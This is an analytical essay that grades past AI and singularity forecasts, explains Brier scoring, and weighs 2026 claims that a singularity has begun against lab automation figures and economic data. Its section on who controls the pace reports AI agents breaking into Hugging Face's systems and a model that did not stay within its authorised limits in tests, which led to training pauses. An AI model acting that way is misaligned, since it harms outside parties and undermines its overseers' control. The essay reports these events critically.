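| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost everything | 2027 | Open |

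The American historian Adams based his "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal output (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). He thought output had doubled about every ten years. Twelve more doublings would have multiplied it by 4,096, but it has grown only about tenfold since his time. Like von Foerster's date for an infinite population, his forecast failed because growth slowed long before the deadline.

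Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave their four predictions ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), based on a talk from the year before. The predicted proof of a new theorem didn't come until at least 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The prediction about music is hard to judge. A computer at the University of Illinois had already composed a string quartet by 1957, but Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to admire such music, or how many. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and that was wrong too.

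Good's prediction is harder to judge because he gave a probability, though a vague one. An event with a 51 percent chance fails to happen nearly half the time. No ultraintelligent machine existed in 2000, which counts against his prediction, but less than if he had said one was certain.

Moravec's hardware forecast did best. Since the early 2020s, graphics cards costing $1,000 to $2,000 have done close to 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. They reach that speed only when they can do many operations at once, so they aren't quite the general-purpose computers he had in mind. Nobody can check whether that much computing power matches a brain's.

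Musk's claim and Amodei's both come from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and neither man named a test. Musk's claim still fails on any ordinary reading, because GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored zero on the ten-part AGI scale for storing new memories, which any healthy adult can do. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "2026 or 2027", so his forecast has another year to run. He used "almost" twice, and without a list of tasks, whether he was right could depend on how that word is read.

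Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has a similar weakness. Nothing qualified before 2005, so the early limit held. But he counted computer networks together with their users as a possible superhuman mind, so after 2030 a defender could claim that the internet had become one. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is easier to check because his bet with Kapor sets a detailed test for at least part of it.

Assessments of Kurzweil's earlier predictions differ widely. He graded 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged slightly under half of a sample of them correct, and judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false. Some of the difference comes from vague wording, which forecasters tend to read in their own favour.

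### Always about twenty years away

A few famous failures can't show how predictions about AI usually turn out, because people remember the worst ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned. Its compilers searched books, papers and news reports since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of those 95 predictions to a single year, using the median where the source allowed it, and subtracted the year it was made.

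More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. If forecasters in 1960 and in 2010 both choose about twenty years, we learn more from their dates about what seems a comfortable distance than about AI. Twenty years is close enough to attract interest, but far enough away that the forecaster may well have retired before anyone checks. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the more cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it.

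Armstrong and Sotala's other well-known finding was that experts' dates looked just like those of laymen, and like past predictions that had already failed. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace undermined the comparison with laymen. She noticed that the public data didn't divide people into experts and laymen, and traced the comparison to a mistake in the spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their paper therefore isn't evidence that expertise is useless, though many writers still cite it as if it were.

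The collection also leans towards early dates, because people who expect AI in 200 years seldom write articles about it. The predictors meant different things by human-level AI, and some used phrases such as "within a generation", which a reader has to convert into a year. The clustering is probably real, but these problems make its exact size unreliable.

AI Impacts' surveys avoid the first problem by asking everyone on a list. Rather than staying constant, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The predicted date therefore got earlier each time, whereas it would have got later if researchers were only repeating a comfortable number. They were responding to something, although they may have overreacted to one exciting year.

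### Forecasts that were too slow

On benchmarks, by contrast, recent panels have mostly underestimated progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best scores AI systems would have reached by June 2022. They expected 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the actual score was 67.5 percent (*AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022).

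The Forecasting Research Institute found the same in its 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils, in 2035, and the median expert predicted 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four mathematics and language benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

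The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected progress in mathematics to come later than it did. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists their estimates of 22 years until AI could prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 until it could solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before either. AI was producing major proofs by 2026. A median forecast gives a 50% chance of an earlier arrival, so an early arrival doesn't refute it, but being off by this much, three years instead of 22, suggests that respondents badly misjudged which tasks would be hard.

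These results don't cancel out the failed forecasts in the table of old dates. People have tended to expect human-level AI too early and particular test scores too late. Both errors can come from wrongly believing that a task needs general intelligence. A forecaster who believes this will tend to think the task is far off, and to take success at it as a sign that general intelligence has arrived. Chess misled people this way. If a panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks, that is a good reason to shorten its timelines for benchmarks, but a weaker reason to shorten its AGI timelines by the same factor.

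### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* deserves credit for making numerical predictions that could be proved wrong soon after publication. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. Measured quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

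In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's later median of mid-2028 for an automated coder. The calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65 percent. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, which had hardly begun in the period graded.

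One of the misses may be partly due to a faulty benchmark. The scenario had coding agents reach 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was about 75 percent. OpenAI later found so many faulty problems in the benchmark that a system failing only those would have scored just under 85 percent.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, so their result calls for the same caution as Kurzweil's 86 percent. The result was unflattering and most of the numbers are public, so the grade for measured quantities seems fairly reliable. The forecasters had more room to be generous when they judged the predictions without numbers.

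### How to score a probability

"Right" and "wrong" are crude verdicts for someone who gives probabilities. The usual alternative is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event it is

score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Certainty scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

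In the institute's tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI won it, so their Brier scores, where lower is better, are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored much better, at 0.25, though this comparison covers only one question.

The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who exaggerates to attract attention, or hedges to avoid blame, should therefore expect a worse score.

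Scoring a forecast for a distant event requires probabilities for several dates, not just a median. The 2023 survey's forecast was a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the first forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 90 percent would get 0.81. A prediction that it will arrive by 2027, with no probability attached, can't be given a Brier score.

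A singularity would happen at most once, so forecasters would have to be judged on a single score, which depends too much on luck. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30 percent, and one forecaster says 30 percent while another says 80. On one question, the second forecaster gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 30 percent of the time. On ten independent questions of the same kind, the second forecaster gets the better total score only if at least six of the events happen, which has about a 5 percent chance.

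Forecasters therefore need intermediate questions that resolve within a year or two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores one such survey, which asked people at the start of 2025 how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Ten benchmarks that rise and fall together provide much less information than ten independent questions, so a good set covers different things, such as revenue, electricity use and the share of research done without human help.

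The questions must also be ones that people with rival views would answer differently. In the 1980s, questions about the size of the world's population would still have favoured von Foerster's formula, but a question about its growth rate would have shown that the formula was failing. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion may all expect higher benchmark scores next year, so they would learn more by forecasting whether software progress will speed up while staff and computing grow no faster than before.

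## Checking the claim that the singularity has begun

We can check the 2026 claims now, because they describe the present. Finding out which event each speaker meant is harder. The table lists the main statements and the sense of "singularity" closest to each.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | An event still to come |
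| 22 July | Elon Musk, SpaceX and Tesla | "We are in the Singularity" | None given |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Intelligence explosion, in a mild form |
| 17 October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | Accelerating progress |
| 22 November | Elon Musk | Superintelligence has undeniably arrived | Superhuman minds |
| 22 November | Alexandr Wang, Meta | Superintelligence is arriving and will soon automate AI research | Superhuman minds, then an explosion |

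Hassabis made forecasts but did not say that the singularity had begun. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that he called current progress in AI agents a dress rehearsal. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports that he had predicted in April that AGI would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed" and could arrive within five years.

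Altman made his remark on a podcast, and Zahn quotes him as adding that this was the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table". He had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code without people. In the reported podcast remarks, he neither makes that distinction nor mentions a new result that would justify dropping it.

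Clark gave the fullest argument in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. The text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), describes a singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark cites AI's part in proposed solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI are in trials. AI systems can also operate laboratory equipment remotely.

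These examples show what AI can do, but they don't measure the pace of science. Clark says that research productivity has been falling for half a century, and it could keep falling despite a handful of striking results. The results are also most impressive in mathematics, where people can check an answer without a long experiment. A drug that AI designed in a week would still have to go through years of trials. Clark quotes Vinge on minds greater than human ones driving progress, but Asianet Newsable reports that Clark expects every scientist to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts, which would mean that people were still directing the work.

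### What the critics denied

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he did not believe the threshold had been met and that he thought Altman didn't believe it either. He pointed out that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong objection if Altman meant Good's intelligence explosion, since a company whose machines were already improving themselves in that way would not set this as a target for two years later.

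Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because AI systems can't yet keep learning from their work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also compared a singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller wouldn't notice crossing the event horizon. If he is right, life going on as usual is poor evidence that a singularity hasn't begun. But people can still measure the pace of AI research.

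The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". His complaint is fair to Musk and mostly fair to Altman, but Clark did define it. Marcus also argued that people could still shut the systems off, and doubted that a singularity would come this decade. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up", although he had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two statements are compatible, since AGI need not lead to runaway progress.

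The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything", but Good's loop doesn't require them to.

### The proof of November

The strongest new evidence came after these exchanges. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported three days later that nobody had checked the work. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) gives a more precise account. Alpöge published about 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By 21 November several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and the community that maintains Lean's mathematical library was fully confident in it. But people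 do not yet understand it, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that, for now, nobody even knows why the theorem is true.

Musk took the proof as evidence of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). His reply works against Musk's claim because a superintelligence has to exceed people in nearly every field. It would be a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require AI that can drive. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk's post did not name the model he meant or offer specific evidence.

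Wang reasoned that the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than AI research, so models that can help prove it will be able to automate all of AI research. Proving the hypothesis may require harder thinking, but a checker can easily accept or reject each step of a proof, whereas the value of an idea in AI often becomes clear only after an expensive training run. Wang also grants that models needed know-how and context, as well as intelligence, to become useful in other areas, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. This weakens his inference, because models might still lack the know-how and context that AI research requires.

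Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argues more broadly that AI now produces new knowledge, some of which helps to build better AI. He marks which of the autumn's results nobody outside had checked, including six papers that Google's AI agents posted in one day. His best example of AI helping to improve AI is an OpenAI proof about multiplying matrices, the basic operation of modern AI. It shows that the number of arithmetic steps grows with matrix size to the power of at most 9/4, where the previous record was about 2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would cut the steps to about a third if nothing else changed. But earlier record-setting methods had too much fixed overhead to be practical on any real computer, so a better exponent doesn't by itself make AI cheaper to train.

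### The loop inside the laboratories

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the most quoted measure of research automation. According to Anthropic, the share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent six months later. "Leads" means that Claude directs the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. An outsider can't tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from giving them more work to lead.

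The figure is also weak evidence of a large speedup. Suppose it measures shares of working time, and that the part Claude leads takes no time. The other 74 percent would still take as long as before, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Anthropic has sped up by more than that, the rest must come mainly from AI helping with work that people lead. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, supports this. Staff told METR that research advances mostly with AI's assistance, and much less through contributions that AI makes alone.

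OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A rule that forbids human help would count the tasks that needed intervention as failures.

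AI does research much better when people define success for it. On one internal test of making training code faster, Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold improvement, while a skilled person managed about fourfold. In an AI safety project, agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak and a strong result, compared with 23 percent for two researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic said that models remain much weaker at choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

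*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) removed much of that support. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the contrast with the 97 percent suggests that in mid-2026 agents were limited more by their judgment of what is worth finding than by their ability to carry out the work.

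Separate estimates address whether all this has sped up progress, and they rose during the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic put the speedup at at least 1.5 times in its September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, but did not claim a sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, and METR then estimated 1.9. METR included unreleased models that the earlier estimates had left out, so these figures don't show that the speedup grew from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks.

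METR gives a wide range for the true figure, from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling.

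A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. On 10 November the company declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. A technical document dated one day earlier said that the company's newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the one in the prospectus is partly a forecast, so it can't serve as an observation that the singularity has begun.

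METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the evidence in an earlier risk report for relying on a small staff survey and overlooking the possibility that research could speed up considerably before AI could do all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August included an updated threshold, so the company's verdicts from before and after that month are not fully comparable.

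Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He defended the heavy redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason to withhold them, but Anthropic still wrote the threshold, changed it, judged itself against it and withheld most of the evidence. METR's access makes this much better evidence than a bare assertion, though still well short of a test that a sceptic could have agreed to in advance.

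The feedback loop is real and has probably become much stronger in a year. People still choose the problems and judge the results, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether each gain leads to a larger one. The gap between Anthropic's leading models shrank from 444 days to about 60, but that doesn't settle the question, because the company may be releasing smaller improvements more often.

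### Looking for it in the economy

If machines had started a runaway process that mattered outside the laboratory, it should eventually show up in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus worked out which signs to look for in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021. For concreteness, he counted growth of more than 20 percent a year as a singularity.

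His model asks how well information can replace everything else. In simplified form, let I be information capital, such as computers and software, and let X be all other inputs. Output is

Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a sets the weight of the other inputs. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the same quantity that decides whether AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so I grows much faster than X.

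Suppose I and X each start with half of all income, and I grows a hundredfold while X stays fixed. If σ is 2, information's share of income rises to 91 percent, and the economy eventually grows almost as fast as its computers. If σ is 0.5, information's share falls to 1 percent, with the rest going to the scarce inputs, and cheap computing eventually adds little to growth.

Consumers also have to shift their spending towards information goods. If they spend the savings from cheap software on haircuts, housing and nursing, slow-growing industries take up more of the economy and hold back total growth. Nordhaus found little sign that spending was shifting fast enough to prevent this.

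The table sets six predictions of a model with σ above 1 beside recent American data.

| Prediction | Recent evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, no faster than in the internet boom | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Labour's share of business income fell from about 64% in 2000 to 54% in late 2025 | Weakly positive |
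| Information makes up more of investment | Four large technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster than output | One year's data centres are small beside a capital stock of well over $50 trillion | Unclear |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Official computer prices fell fastest in the late 1990s | Negative |
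| Wages eventually grow faster | Pay after inflation has shown no takeoff | Negative |

Nordhaus found similarly mixed evidence in older data. Capital's share and information's share of capital pointed towards a singularity, but most other indicators did not, and even the favourable trends put it about a century away. Newer figures for capital's share don't change that. Labour's share fell by about 10 percentage points in 25 years, mostly before modern AI. At that pace, capital's share would take another 110 years to reach 90 percent.

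Investment has changed more than any other result. Tom's Hardware reported the $725 billion plan in 2026, after the companies' first-quarter results. If their spending kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of the present American economy. So either the boom slows down within a few years or the economy starts to grow very fast. However, the spending only shows that the companies expect large returns, and they could be wrong, as railway investors once were.

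Share prices suggest different expectations. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, lost its whole gain for 2026 in the week of Wang's warning. This fall isn't good evidence against a singularity, because investors could believe in one and still doubt that today's companies would keep the profits, or that anybody would keep control.

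Evidence on jobs and productivity also points to delays between a capability and its effects. The Decoder reported that by July no study had found a significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole, although one by the Federal Reserve Board found about 500,000 fewer programming jobs after three years than expected. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes AI self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

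Clark's economic scenario is also a forecast. Report.az's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) reports that he puts American output at $44 trillion in 2030, up from just over $30 trillion, and admits that this "sounds very outlandish". The increase implies growth of about 9 percent a year for four years, or about 7 percent in real terms if the figure includes ordinary inflation. Either rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, but less than half of Nordhaus's threshold. The scenario also assumes that AI will keep improving and bring new industries with it, so it can't be evidence for those developments.

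Robin Hanson, who studied past growth regimes, objected that Nordhaus was using his model to look for the wrong change. In Hanson's view, growth would explode once factories could make a good substitute for human workers, because the supply of labour could then grow as fast as industry could build machines. Computers might get cheaper for decades before that without much effect, since people would remain the scarce input. This seems to me a sound criticism of extrapolating capital's share for a century, because a slow trend is weak evidence about what happens after a threshold.

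Such tests may also turn positive too late to be useful as a warning. Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent of an economy's output, and that amount doubles every year while everything else grows by 2 percent. After three years, total growth is 2.7 percent, which looks like an ordinary good year. Five years after that, it is almost 20 percent. Statisticians need months to publish their figures and often revise them for years, so a government that waited for clear proof might have only two or three years to act. The negative results are therefore good evidence that no economic singularity is under way now, but only weak evidence that none will be under way in 2030.

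### Who controls the pace

Several of the speakers expect people to lose control of AI's development, but people were still able to interrupt it in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. In September OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models after new incidents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

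These decisions support Marcus's point that people can still switch the systems off. In July, when more than 1,100 AI researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao expressed a fear that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The decisions also count against that fear, because two companies stopped parts of their work, at least for a few weeks.

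The order of events is less reassuring, because it shows that OpenAI was not supervising its agents as they acted. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI did contain the agents, and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that they had never departed from the goal of a high test score. The author James Barrat therefore went too far when he cited the attack as proof that AI had already "slipped from our control".

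Stopping one training run is also different from controlling the pace of a whole industry. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, during METR's investigation, which found his company moving almost twice as fast as before. This finding doesn't prove that the pauses failed, because a pause of a few weeks would hardly show in a measurement that covers a year. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Huang and President Trump opposed it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an industry-wide cap on development, and Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Both requests suggest that voluntary restraint had not been enough.

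The pauses show little about the strength of the feedback loop, because even a loop that would run away if left alone stops when its owners cut off the computers. They do show that the owners could still decide to stop it in 2026. Chalmers thought such a decision was the obstacle most likely to prevent a singularity.

### A verdict for each sense

If the singularity means accelerating progress, the claim that it has begun is unproven. Mathematics and programming have sped up remarkably, but neither Clark's examples nor the economic data show the same for science or human life as a whole. Anyone who says a runaway process has begun is also predicting that it will continue. World population growth seemed to be a runaway process in 1960, but its acceleration ended within the decade.

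Judging by the public evidence, an intelligence explosion in Good's sense has not begun. No machine surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work, and people still direct the research that produces new models. If the definition requires only a self-sustaining loop, the answer is less certain, because the companies hold the data needed to settle it. Published estimates still put the loop below the point where it could sustain itself.

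Whether Vinge's superhuman minds have arrived is a closer call than it was a year ago. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, by an argument that no person yet understands, is superhuman at something people value highly. But Alpöge guided the work, and current systems don't keep learning as they go. A system with one superhuman ability is not yet a superhuman mind that drives progress in place of people.

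The merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicted has not happened. No implant yet helps healthy people think better, and the most capable AI systems run in data centres, separate from the people who use them. His forecast of human-level machines by 2029 could still prove correct, but nothing announced in 2026 brings the merger much nearer.
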